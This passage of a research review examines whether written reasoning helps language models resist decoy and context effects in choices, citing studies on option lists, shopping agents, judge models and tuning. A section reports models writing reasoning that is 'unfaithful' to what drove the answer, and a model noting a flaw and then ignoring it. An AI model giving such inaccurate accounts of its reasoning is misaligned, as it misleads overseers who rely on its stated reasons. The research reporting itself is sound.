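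The compromise effect does not appear. D has the most patient care and the least clinical experience, B is the reverse, and A comes second on both. A beats D only if clinical experience gets more attention than patient care, and beats B only if it gets less. Both conditions can't hold at once, so A, the middle candidate, can never become the favourite.

Basu Mallik and colleagues define the attraction effect as a reversal of the order of A and B, which is a looser test than a rise in A's own share. Here A's share falls from 35% to 30%, and under this model's rule it always falls when the list grows from two candidates to three. The rule therefore explains how adding C can violate IIA, but not why GPT-4 picked the target more often after the decoy was added.

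The other limit is that the ratio shifts towards A even without limited attention. If the chooser pays full attention to both attributes, A and B start at 50% each, and adding C gives 41.7% for A, 33.3% for B and 25% for C. Unequal attention only gives B an initial lead for the decoy to overturn. The shift comes from counting ranks and ignoring the amounts, so that A's one-year advantage over C on clinical decision-making counts as much as B's three-year advantage over A. Counting ranks is still a shortcut, which a full calculation with years would avoid.

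The additive rule predicts that a nurse with 2 years of each kind of experience would barely change the balance between A and B, which is roughly what Valkanova and Yordanov found in their hiring study. But they also found strong signs of the compromise effect in GPT-4, and the rule cannot produce that effect.

### Comparisons that get harder as the list grows

The clearest evidence that models struggle to compare options comes from questions with long lists of them. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with exactly one correct option and raised the number of options from 5 to 160. The tasks included finding the passage that answers a question, choosing a diagnosis for a hospital patient and assigning a paper to a scientific field. On 1,000 questions of the passage task, Qwen3-30B fell from 99.3% correct to 91.2%, the 8-billion-parameter Llama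 3.1 from 95.3% to 62.2%, and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini from 88.0% to 28.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 held up better, but its accuracy also fell. It got 98.5% of diagnoses right with 5 options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640.

The longer prompt was not the main cause. When Lin and colleagues kept the options fixed and added up to 7,520 tokens of neutral filler, the change in average accuracy ranged from a 6.5-point drop to a 6.4-point gain, depending on the model and task.

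They also measured the gap between the correct option's score and the score of the strongest wrong option. The gap shrank as the list grew and sometimes became negative, mainly because the correct option's score fell sharply. A shrinking gap does not necessarily show a failure of IIA. The best of 159 wrong options will usually score higher than the best of 4, so the gap would shrink even for a chooser that followed IIA.

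The preference for early options is harder to explain away. With 160 diagnoses on the list, Llama 3.1 picked from the first fifth of the list 81% of the time and Qwen3-30B 46% of the time, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Numbering the options backwards did not remove the preference. In another test, Lin and colleagues found the wrong option the model favoured most, then inserted the correct one at different points in the list. The later the correct option appeared, the more often the model still chose the wrong one. Phi-4-mini favoured early options on the passage task even though its attention weights, which determine how much each part of the prompt feeds into the next token, were higher for later ones. Overlooking the later options would not produce that pattern.

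Splitting the work helped. One method divided the list into small groups, had the model pick a winner from each and repeated this with the winners until one option remained. Another shuffled the full list several times and had the model choose among the winners from the different orders. With 160 passages, Llama 3.1's accuracy was 57.5% with a single pass, 71.0% with grouping and 76.5% with shuffling. Grouping took 42 model calls per question, and shuffling took fewer than 6. However, the size of the gain from shuffling is uncertain, because when Lin and colleagues repeated it with five random seeds to check its stability, they reported 54.4% for what appears to be the same setting, which is below the single pass.

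Lin and colleagues tried chain-of-thought, self-critique, worked examples and pairwise comparison on two small models. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but with all of them accuracy still fell steeply as the number of options grew. Chain-of-thought also did little to reduce the preference for early options. Reducing the number of options in each comparison helped more than reasoning at length about all of them at once. These findings are hard to explain on the simple version of the view.

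None of this is evidence about decoys specifically, because each question had a right answer and no option was designed to dominate another. A list of three nurses is also far shorter than the lists on which these models performed badly.

### Simple rules in an online shop

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found very simple behaviour even when agents chose between just two products. Their software, ABxLab, sits between an AI agent and a shopping website and alters the pages before the agent receives them. The agent had two product pages open in separate tabs and was told to add the best product to the cart. They used 50 pairs of similar products and ten persuasive messages, such as "This product is a best seller!", which they attached to one product, the other or neither. They ran more than 80,000 trials across 17 models, including versions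 in which the two products had equal ratings or equal prices.

The table gives some of the results in percentage points. Each number is how much more often the agent chose a product because it had the higher rating or the lower price. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each from the original pairs.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 |
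| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 65.6 | 6.4 | −6.4 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested |

Most models seem to have compared ratings first and used price when ratings did not settle the choice. When both were equal, the persuasive messages had a large effect, adding 55.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 62.1 for GPT-4o. The direction of a difference mattered much more than its size, so once a product was clearly cheaper, lowering its price further had little effect. Telling the agent that the user was on a tight budget made price outweigh most other considerations. A smaller test with six models and sets of three products gave similar results, with the highest rating adding between 74 and 98 points.

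The view predicts shortcuts such as following one attribute and ignoring how far apart the options are, but there are two reasons not to count this behavior as strong support. First, the agents were told to think step by step and keep notes before every action, and some were reasoning models, such as o3, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The strongest effect of ratings in the main two-product trials, 81.2 points, came from o4-mini. Second, Cherep and colleagues doubt that ideas from the study of people, such as limited attention, are enough to explain these results, since the agents do not share the human constraints behind them.

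The other reason is that decoys cannot exploit the rule they found. An agent that picks the highest-rated product and breaks ties on price will choose the same product after someone adds a dominated one. The rule may also be a fairly sensible response to being told to buy "the best product" for a user with no stated tastes, although ratings are often a poor guide to quality. If these agents show an attraction effect, it must come from cases where the rule doesn't hold, or from a decoy that changes which attribute they follow.

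### Judges that reason before deciding

Researchers often use one model to judge which of two answers from other models is better, and the case for reasoning is strong in this task. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen 3 models with thinking mode on and off. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and showed the models each pair in both orders.

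Thinking raised the accuracy of the largest of the three models, which has 4 billion parameters, from 77.1% to 96.1% on reasoning questions and from 60.1% to 78.8% on a set of difficult comparisons that often depend on subtle differences. It added 3.5 points on safety questions and 1 point on ordinary chat, where the model already scored 95%. Averaged over the four categories, thinking added about 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation, while seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points and used 8 times the computation.

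Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the verdict stayed the same after a change that should not matter. Reversing the order of the two answers left 83.4% of verdicts unchanged without thinking and 91.3% with it. When they added an irrelevant remark, such as that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter, the figures were 89.2% and 93.8%. When they padded the worse answer, the figures were 73.9% and 83.5%.

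Thinking reduced all of these context effects on average, but none of them involves a third option, and part of the improvement may come from better accuracy. A judge that can tell which answer is right is less likely to change its verdict when the order changes. The result may differ when neither option is right. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reported that a Qwen 3 model's position bias grew when it reasoned before choosing between investments.

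Thinking also failed to help in some cases. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored under 50% on the difficult comparisons and on safety with or without thinking, which is worse than guessing. On safety questions, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 95.3% when given a written list of criteria telling it what to look for, and 87.7% when it used thinking instead.

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) gave OpenAI's models and several others 200 questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The rice cooker costs $80, but GPT-3 subtracted 40 from 200 and answered $160. GPT-3 got 10.5% of the questions right, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%. On the 150 mathematical puzzles, adding "Let's think step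 by step" raised GPT-3's score only from 5.3% to 18%.

Hagendorff and Fabi withdrew that preprint in August 2023, and the journal version, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, appeared in October. In it, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) report that the ChatGPT models often wrote out their steps but stayed accurate even when prevented from doing so. The study covered ten generations of OpenAI models, according to an account from Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Kosinski teaches.

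Errors that resemble hasty human thinking nearly disappeared as models improved, so there is some hope that others will too. But written reasoning steps did not fix these errors in a worse model, and a better model avoided them without such steps. Improvement also did not reliably make models less susceptible to decoys. In the hiring study, GPT-4 Turbo was easier to sway than GPT-3.5, even though the GPT-4 generation had nearly eliminated the errors that Hagendorff and colleagues measured.

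### Whether choosing is the kind of task that reasoning helps

Chain-of-thought helps more with some tasks than others. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three research conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain-of-thought and 56.1 without it.

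Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 datasets and saw the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting brought little or no gain on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's answer. They also split problems into planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, and execution, which means solving the equations. The gains came mainly from execution.

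They call a problem symbolic if it has a natural and widely accepted formal system for solving it. "12 × 4" is symbolic, but a question about where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup is not.

The nurse choice arguably falls on the symbolic side. With equal weights and experience measured in years, finding the answer is a matter of adding, and checking for a dominated candidate takes only a few comparisons. Chain-of-thought improves this sort of execution, and a model that carried it out would at least discard C. A and B would then be tied, so the choice between them would have to depend on something other than the arithmetic, which C could still affect.

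An instruction to buy the best headphones has no such formula. No one has said how many dollars a rating point is worth, so the model has to choose the weights before it can calculate anything. The results of Sprague and colleagues suggest that step-by-step prompting should help much less there. The findings on judges fit this only in part. As expected, reasoning questions gained the most and ordinary chat almost nothing, but the difficult comparisons gained nearly as much as the reasoning questions, and few of them look like arithmetic. This may be because Sprague and colleagues tested prompts on models from 2024 and earlier, while Qwen 3's thinking mode was trained into it. They also call for going beyond prompting, for example with models that have had more training in this kind of reasoning.

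They also point out that a fair test should give both methods the same amount of computation, since chain-of-thought uses more. The direct method could use the extra computation to answer several differently worded prompts. Lin and colleagues did a version of this with shuffled lists, and on their main figures it worked better than asking a model to reason.

### Consistent choices in a single letter

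Larger models' one-letter choices between complicated options often do not look crude, which counts against the view that direct answers force models into crude shortcuts. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to book hotel rooms for a user. The rooms varied in view, floor, club access, mini bar, guest smartphone, cancellation terms and price. They combined the 480 possible rooms into 240 pairs, told the models to answer only A or B, and repeated the test with the order of each pair reversed.

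They then fitted a standard statistical model of choice, which gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results for each room. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight on price gives the willingness to pay, meaning how much more the language model would pay for, say, a harbour view. Pseudo-R² measures how well the statistical model fits the choices, and is 0 if the attributes explain nothing and close to 1 if they explain nearly everything. It averaged 0.63 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

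GPT-4o, which has no thinking mode, considered 14 values at a time, and its choices largely fit a weighted sum, with positive weights on all the desirable features and a negative weight on price. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model answering directly can only apply a crude rule. The Gemini result is weaker evidence, because Google's flagship models reason by default and the model may have done so before giving its one-letter reply.

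The same study also has evidence for the other side. Reusens and colleagues left Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Anthropic's Haiku out of the main analysis because they were such poor fits. These models often took whichever room came first, and in some cases the estimates implied that they preferred to pay more. Gemini also relied on a single attribute, price, when the prompt described the user as a student travelling on a budget, and always took the cheaper room.

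Changes in wording easily shifted even the consistent models' valuations. When the prompt described club access as including breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, Llama 3.3 valued it at HK$1,874 a night, while guests in an earlier study had valued it at HK$437. Cutting the description to a bare mention lowered Llama's figure to HK$864. A longer description of the harbour view almost doubled its value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for GPT-4o and Llama. A model can evidently weigh every attribute and still take some of the weights from the wording of the prompt. Adding up the attributes more carefully would not correct those weights.

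We also can't tell from a good fit how these language models would respond to a decoy. The statistical model that Reusens and colleagues used assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and they offered only choices between two rooms, so their data could not reveal a violation.

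## The view that written reasoning can leave the error in place or add to it

Writing out its reasoning would help a model if the decoy works through a shortcut that the model then drops. But the decoy might also influence the reasoning itself. The statement "Candidate A has more of both kinds of experience than Candidate C" is true and easy to write, and it makes A look better. No equivalent statement is true of B. The model might also favour A before it writes anything and then write reasons that fit, or it might include C's numbers in a long chain of reasoning simply because they are in the prompt.

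The best evidence on decoys here comes from studies of people. None of the language model studies includes decoys, and only one has models choose among options with many attributes.

### A reason that is easy to give

Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't tell which option they prefer pick the one supported by the best reasons. Between A and B alone, a person can argue that A's strong attribute matters more or that A is better on balance, but both arguments depend on weights that others may not share. A is better than C, the decoy, whatever the weights are, so the decoy should most affect people who must justify their choice to others whose tastes they don't know.

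Simonson tested this on 372 students in marketing courses at three universities. One group was told that their answers would stay confidential. The other was told that a booklet would list their choices by surname, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify them. The beer and car questions tested the attraction effect by showing some students the options with a decoy and others the options without one.

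| Target | Confidential: share without → with decoy | Expecting to justify: share without → with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper beer | 36% → 42% | 27% → 44% |
| Better beer | 64% → 67% | 73% → 87% |
| Car with the smoother ride | 33% → 59% | 44% → 65% |
| Car with the better mileage | 67% → 69% | 56% → 83% |

The average bias score is about 9 points for the confidential group and 20 points for the group that expected to justify its choices. Each percentage rests on only about 60 students, so single rows are noisy, and the smoother car gained more in the confidential group. By the looser test, which Simonson relied on, the effect was about 17 points larger in the group that expected to justify its choices. A statistical model that allowed for how much each student cared about each attribute also showed a larger effect in that group, where dominating another option multiplied an option's odds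 by about 5.0, compared with about 3.2 in the confidential group.

The evidence that expecting to justify a choice strengthens the compromise effect is weaker. Being in the middle added an average of 17.5 points to an option's share. In a pilot with 147 students, the effect was significantly stronger among those who expected to justify their choices, but in the main study the difference was only 2.6 points and not significant. Simonson notes that the difference was significant at one of the three universities, and that the warning about being evaluated seems to have had less effect at the other two. In a separate study, 100 students judged how a class would react to each choice. They expected less criticism for choosing either a dominating option or a middle option, but thought only the dominating option was easier to justify.

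Simonson also recorded graduate students thinking aloud as they chose, which is roughly the human equivalent of chain-of-thought. One student, choosing a supermarket, had rated the importance of distance 10 out of 10 and variety only 4. The student first picked the nearest shop, A, but then noticed that C had more items than B and was half a mile closer, and said, "so I will change my decision and choose C." The student's own ratings favoured A, but the comparison with the decoy, B, made aloud, overrode them.

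When people chose the dominating option and did not begin by saying which attribute mattered more, 69% of their recordings were longer than the median, compared with 18% when they chose a non-dominating option. This doesn't show that talking caused the effect, because a person who finds a choice hard will probably both talk for longer and look harder for a tie-breaker. Everyone in this part of the study saw the decoys, so there is no bias score to compare.

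The results still count against the effort-saving explanation. Students who expected to justify their choices spent longer on the questionnaire (25.7 minutes against 23.0) and showed a larger attraction effect. If the decoy mainly helped people avoid work, it should have affected the group that worked longer less.

The reply is that the kind of justification matters. In two experiments with 62 and 242 people, Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013, *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*) found that reminding some participants that they might regret their decision eliminated the decoy effect. Having to account for the choice to someone else did not reduce the effect and may have increased it. The researchers suggest that beating the decoy is a weak reason to choose an option, one that seems good enough for an outside audience but that people reject when they examine their choice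 more critically for their own sake.

It isn't clear which of these situations a language model's written reasoning resembles. A model that explains its recommendation to a user has an audience, while a hidden chain of reasoning is more like private checking, and neither involves anything like a person's fear of regret. Of the model studies, Xie and colleagues' prompts asking for pros and cons come closest to Simonson's experiment. The context effects persisted, but without a measured comparison with direct answers, it is unclear whether the written reasons made them larger.

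### A leaning that comes before the text

Written reasons may also come too late to affect the choice. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured which answer a model favoured before it had written anything. They gave three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, multiple-choice questions and calculated the probability of each answer without any reasoning. The strength of the leaning came from the entropy of these probabilities, scaled so that 1 means the model favours no answer and 0 means it is certain:

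entropy = −(1 / log n) × Σ P(i) log P(i)

where n is the number of answers and P(i) is the probability of answer i. With two answers, a 50/50 split scores 1 and a 90/10 split scores about 0.47.

The models then wrote out their reasoning and answered again. Wan and colleagues had four stronger models read the reasoning and vote on which answer it supported, regardless of the original model's final choice. They looked most closely at Mistral on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. When Mistral strongly favoured an answer at the start, its reasoning was shorter, discussed that answer more and gave fewer reasons against the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support that answer.

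That is a correlation, and a model may keep its first answer because the answer is right. A second test is harder to explain that way. Wan and colleagues gave a model reasoning written by another model, which supported a different answer from the one it had initially favoured and contained enough information to settle the question. When the model had strongly favoured its first answer, it switched to the answer the reasoning supported only 38% to 51% of the time, depending on the models and the questions. When it had weakly favoured its first answer, it switched 57% to 83% of the time.

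There are good reasons not to overstate this view. Chain-of-thought still raised accuracy in most combinations of model and question set. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo, whose leanings were weaker, rose from 62.3% to 76.6%, while Mistral fell from 71.1% to 69.0%. The models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each wrote a single pass of reasoning. Wan and colleagues note that they did not study reasoning models, which can revise their reasoning partway through.

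With a decoy, the effect of written reasoning depends largely on how strongly the model leans toward one option at first. If the leaning is weak, the reasoning could easily decide the outcome. But the leaning can be strong even when two nurses are evenly matched. In the hiring study, GPT-4 often gave nearly the same answer every time for a given order of candidates, so its average can be close to 50/50 even when it leans strongly in each separate prompt. The evidence from Wan and colleagues suggests that written reasoning is least likely to change these strong leanings.

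The worry that written steps can leave out what produced the answer predates reasoning models. In a 2023 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, Miles Turpin and colleagues called such explanations "unfaithful". The newest work on the problem has found that models sometimes write down exactly what is wrong and then ignore it.

### A flaw that models notice only in isolation

In June 2026, Pradhan and Goley's *Trust, but Don't Verify* tested six models: Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and OLMo 3.1 Think. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, but these six are much closer to current models than the ones in the hiring study.

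Each trial showed the model a workplace chat in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source, an analyst, sometimes gave impossible statistics. In one version, the analyst reported 75% from a sample of 2,400 customers, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval about 3.5 points wide, so the reported width of 0.06 points is impossible. When shown only this claim, each of the six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time.

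To measure the analyst's influence in the chat, Pradhan and Goley used an index:

index = (y − c) / (a − c)

where y is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's figure and c is the average of the other sources. It is 0 if the model follows the others and 1 if it follows the analyst. In one trial the others were at about 82% and the analyst at 49%. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval looked suspiciously tight, decided to give the analyst "significant weight" anyway, and planned to estimate 52% to 55%. That is an index of 0.8 to 0.9.

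When the analyst disagreed with all the others, the average index with impossible statistics ranged from 0.24 for Qwen to 0.67 for Opus, and no model's index was more than 0.10 higher with valid statistics. In the customer scenario, Sonnet questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its reasoning but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases. Opus questioned it in 15% and endorsed the analyst in about two thirds of those cases.

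The failure varied more across scenarios than these averages show. They include a marketing scenario whose flaw took specialist knowledge to spot. The models rarely spotted it even in isolation, so that scenario can't show them failing to use an ability they had. In the customer scenario, where the flaw was easiest to see, three models gave the impossible statistics almost no extra weight. The analyst's share of the sources' total influence was the same with impossible statistics as with none for Opus (60%) and Sonnet (44%), and nearly the same for GPT-5.4 (46% with impossible statistics, 45% with none). The public health scenario is the clearest failure. Opus found the flaw 96% of the time in isolation, yet the analyst's share of influence was 84% with impossible statistics and 75% with valid ones.

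Pradhan and Goley also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal activity, on the two open models, Qwen and OLMo. The probes used the activity at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. When the claim stood alone, probes trained on one scenario could usually separate valid from impossible statistics in another, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 on average, where 0.5 is guessing. With all four sources in the prompt, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The failure also appeared both with and without reasoning.

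They conclude that the problem is "present before reasoning begins" and that reasoning does not correct it. They caution that although the model's state before reasoning is enough to produce the failure, this doesn't prove that the same state drives the answer during a long chain of reasoning. They add that a signal their probes could not read may have survived.

Telling the models to think carefully and evaluate every source critically changed little. A checklist naming the exact statistical checks lowered Opus's index by 0.39 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.18 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket skepticism. That description seems slightly too strong for GPT-5.4, whose index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones.

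None of these trials included a decoy, and the models mostly gave estimates instead of choosing. The results still resemble decoy effects, because a model can have information about one item and fail to use it when shown several. The investment tests of June 2026 found a similar failure. A clearly worse option shifted the models' choices between two good ones, even though the models almost always identified a worse option when shown one.

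Two other studies describe models working backwards from an answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that, on questions about what other people know and believe, reasoning models often skipped the deduction and looked for ways to justify the options they were given. Having them reason first and then match their conclusion to the options countered this. For the nurses, that would mean deciding what makes a good candidate before comparing A with C. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives one example, chosen to illustrate how thinking can go wrong, in which thinking led a model to search for confirmation of what it already believed. Without thinking, the same model sent a neutral query and found the answer in one search.

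### What a long chain of reasoning takes in

Even a model that doesn't initially favor any answer may do worse if it reasons for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out when this happens. The simplest began with something like "You have an apple and an orange", added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of Python code, and ended by asking how many fruits there were. The answer was always 2.

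The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. First, they set a reasoning budget and compared the averages. Second, they had each model answer the same question five times with no set length and sorted the answers from shortest to longest. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right on the version with probabilities. With longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% on that version and to about 80% on the version with Python code. With five irrelevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much more stable.

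Claude's reasoning often turned to the irrelevant details, came back to the simple answer and then moved away from it again. Gema and colleagues note that the models tried to use everything in the prompt, which is often what a user wants. Someone who lists three candidates generally expects the recruiter to consider all three.

Sorting answers by length may not show that longer reasoning causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already confused. The results with a set budget avoid most of this problem. Opus 4 got worse in those results too, but R1's collapse appeared only in the sorted answers.

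Another of their tasks is closer to choosing among options, because it depends on how much weight a model gives each attribute. The models predicted students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, far more than anything else. Without reasoning, Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study hours. As the reasoning grew longer, they depended more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. A model choosing headphones could likewise change the weights it gives price and quality for no good reason. The nurse prompt gives a model less scope to do this, because it states that the two kinds of experience are equally important.

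With longer reasoning budgets, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini got worse at predicting grades, but Qwen3-32B got better and several models showed no clear trend. Showing the models examples of other students with their grades largely corrected the problem, because the models could compare each new student with similar ones.

Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant sentences to its problems. Most of their own tasks are synthetic, built to isolate particular failures, and they warn that such tasks may underestimate these failures in more complex real-world use. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

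Later work also finds that the effect of reasoning depends on the task. A January 2026 survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of reasoning and then falls. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense run on models including Claude Opus 4.6, found that extended thinking helped with questions about social intent but hurt on some questions about naive physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

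The content of the extra material in the prompt also matters. In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added short passages to 6,828 school science questions and tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, with thinking mode on and off. Some passages were helpful, some were on topic but irrelevant, and some were false. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Added passages | Qwen, thinking off | Qwen, thinking on | Hunyuan, thinking off | Hunyuan, thinking on |
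|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| Two irrelevant | 86.2 | 94.9 | 73.0 | 82.5 |
| Two misleading | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |

Zhao and colleagues describe thinking mode as a double-edged sword that amplifies the harm from misleading text, but it is fairer to say that false passages removed most of the benefit of thinking. Two false passages lowered Qwen's accuracy by 19 points with thinking on and 11 with it off, yet Qwen was still slightly more accurate with thinking on, and Hunyuan was only about a point less accurate with it on. Irrelevant passages removed very little of the benefit.

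A decoy is not clearly an irrelevant passage or a misleading one. Candidate C's application contains nothing false, so it gives a model no error to believe, but C is also one of the available answers and not just background. Thinking should work well against decoys if they act like irrelevant passages, but help much less if they act like misleading ones. The 2026 experiments that vary the amount of reasoning in choice and bias tasks are a better guide to this than science questions.

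### Tasks where deliberation makes people worse

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on six of these tasks and finds that chain-of-thought clearly hurts performance on three.

In one test, models saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o scored 87.5% with direct answers and 64.4% with chain-of-thought. On a smaller set, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o answering directly scored 94.0%, although that compares two different models. In another test, all six models that could process images got worse at matching faces when they reasoned first, though one model's drop was not statistically significant.

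The third task is the most suggestive for decoys. Models learned to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature indicated the right group 80% of the time, and the licence plate identified each vehicle uniquely. With direct answers, GPT-4o learned the whole list in about 3 passes on average. With chain-of-thought, it averaged 12.5 passes, often failed to learn the list within the limit of 15, and got stuck at about 8 vehicles out of 10. It kept returning to the rule that was right 80% of the time, although the correct answers were already in its prompt. Firmly telling it to match licence plates brought its performance back to the level of direct answers.

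"A beats C on everything" is also a neat rule that is easy to put into words. Simonson's students and GPT-4o both seem to have given such rules too much weight when they had to spell out their thinking. The resemblance is loose, because GPT-4o's task had a correct answer and a recruiter's choice between A and B does not.

Chain-of-thought had mixed effects on the other three tasks, one of which was a choice among options with many attributes. In the original experiment, people read 48 statements about four apartments, and those who then deliberated chose worse than those who did something else before choosing. Liu and colleagues gave models four apartments with 80 features each. GPT-4o had rated how much each feature would matter to an average tenant, and the best apartment was the one with the highest total rating.

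| Model | Close contest: direct → chain-of-thought | Clear winner: direct → chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% → 45% | 80% → 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% → 62% | 81% → 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% → 50% | 72% → 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% → 6% | 43% → 20% |

Llama often failed to give any answer after deliberating, which explains its scores. Chain-of-thought mostly helped the other three models. People can't hold 48 statements in mind, so they have to rely on an overall impression, but the models had every statement in the prompt and, as their reasoning shows, could roughly add up the importance of each one. This supports the view that models err because they reason too little.

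These models are from 2024, and the test has no decoy. With 80 randomly chosen features, one apartment will almost never be at least as good as another on all of them, so the models had no easy "A beats C" comparison to write down. Adding up the features could also identify the correct apartment, whereas adding up the nurses' experience leaves A and B tied.

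## The view that the shift is learned, or a reasonable reading of the option list

Even a model that reasons at great length could favour the target if its training had taught it to, or if the decoy gave it a good reason to. A trained habit would call for different training, but a sound inference from the list might not need correcting.

### Two phones, then three

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, in *Instructed to Bias* (first posted in 2023, published in 2024), tested whether training makes models more susceptible to decoys. They asked models to choose among phones, frying pans, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating. In one list the competitor cost $130 with a rating of 40, the target cost $350 with a rating of 60, and the decoy cost $438 with a rating of 60. The target dominates the decoy because it has the same rating at a lower price, but the competitor does not,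 because its rating is lower.

The control set had 432 prompts with two options each, and the treatment set had 5,184 prompts with a decoy added. Both sets used four wordings and every order of the options.

Itzhak and colleagues reported bias scores as fractions, so a rise in the target's share from 70% to 90% scores 0.20. They calculated separate scores for lists in which the target was the more expensive of the two original options and for lists in which it was the cheaper. They compared models before and after tuning. Some had only instruction tuning, and one also had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers steer further training.

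| Model | Tuning | Expensive target | Cheap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (DaVinci) | none | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | instruction tuning | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | instruction tuning and RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | none | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | instruction tuning | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instruction tuning | 0.24 | −0.03 |

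Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces biases or amplifies them. That fits two of the three biases they tested, a preference for sure prizes and a tendency to accept arguments with believable conclusions, which both rose in all three model families. The results for the third, the decoy effect, are much more mixed, with only three of the eight scores for tuned models above zero.

The GPT-3 results probably reflect option position more than decoys. DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, and a model that chooses only by position scores −0.17 over all orders, exactly DaVinci's score for cheap targets. Tuning could therefore have produced most of the rise to 0.08 by weakening the tendency to choose by position.

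Flan-T5 erred differently. Without a decoy, it picked the more expensive option nearly 100% of the time, so adding a decoy could hardly increase how often it chose an expensive target. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose that dominated option instead. Its score of −0.18 comes from this preference for high prices.

The clearest remaining signs that tuning produced an attraction effect are Flan-T5's 0.20 for cheap targets and Mistral Instruct's 0.24 for expensive ones. The Mistral figure is an average over products, and the effect was statistically significant for only some of them. Mistral Instruct's decoy scores for properties also fell when the prompt began with a few neutral examples, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one.

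GPT-4 showed the strongest decoy effect in the study. Because it sometimes declined to choose, the researchers added one neutral example to the prompt. With that example, GPT-4 scored 0.38 for expensive targets and 0.05 for cheap ones, while DaVinci-003 scored 0.00 and 0.03. OpenAI never released GPT-4's untuned version, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the 0.38 comes from tuning. For that reason, the researchers used GPT-4 only as a reference point.

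### What tuning inherits

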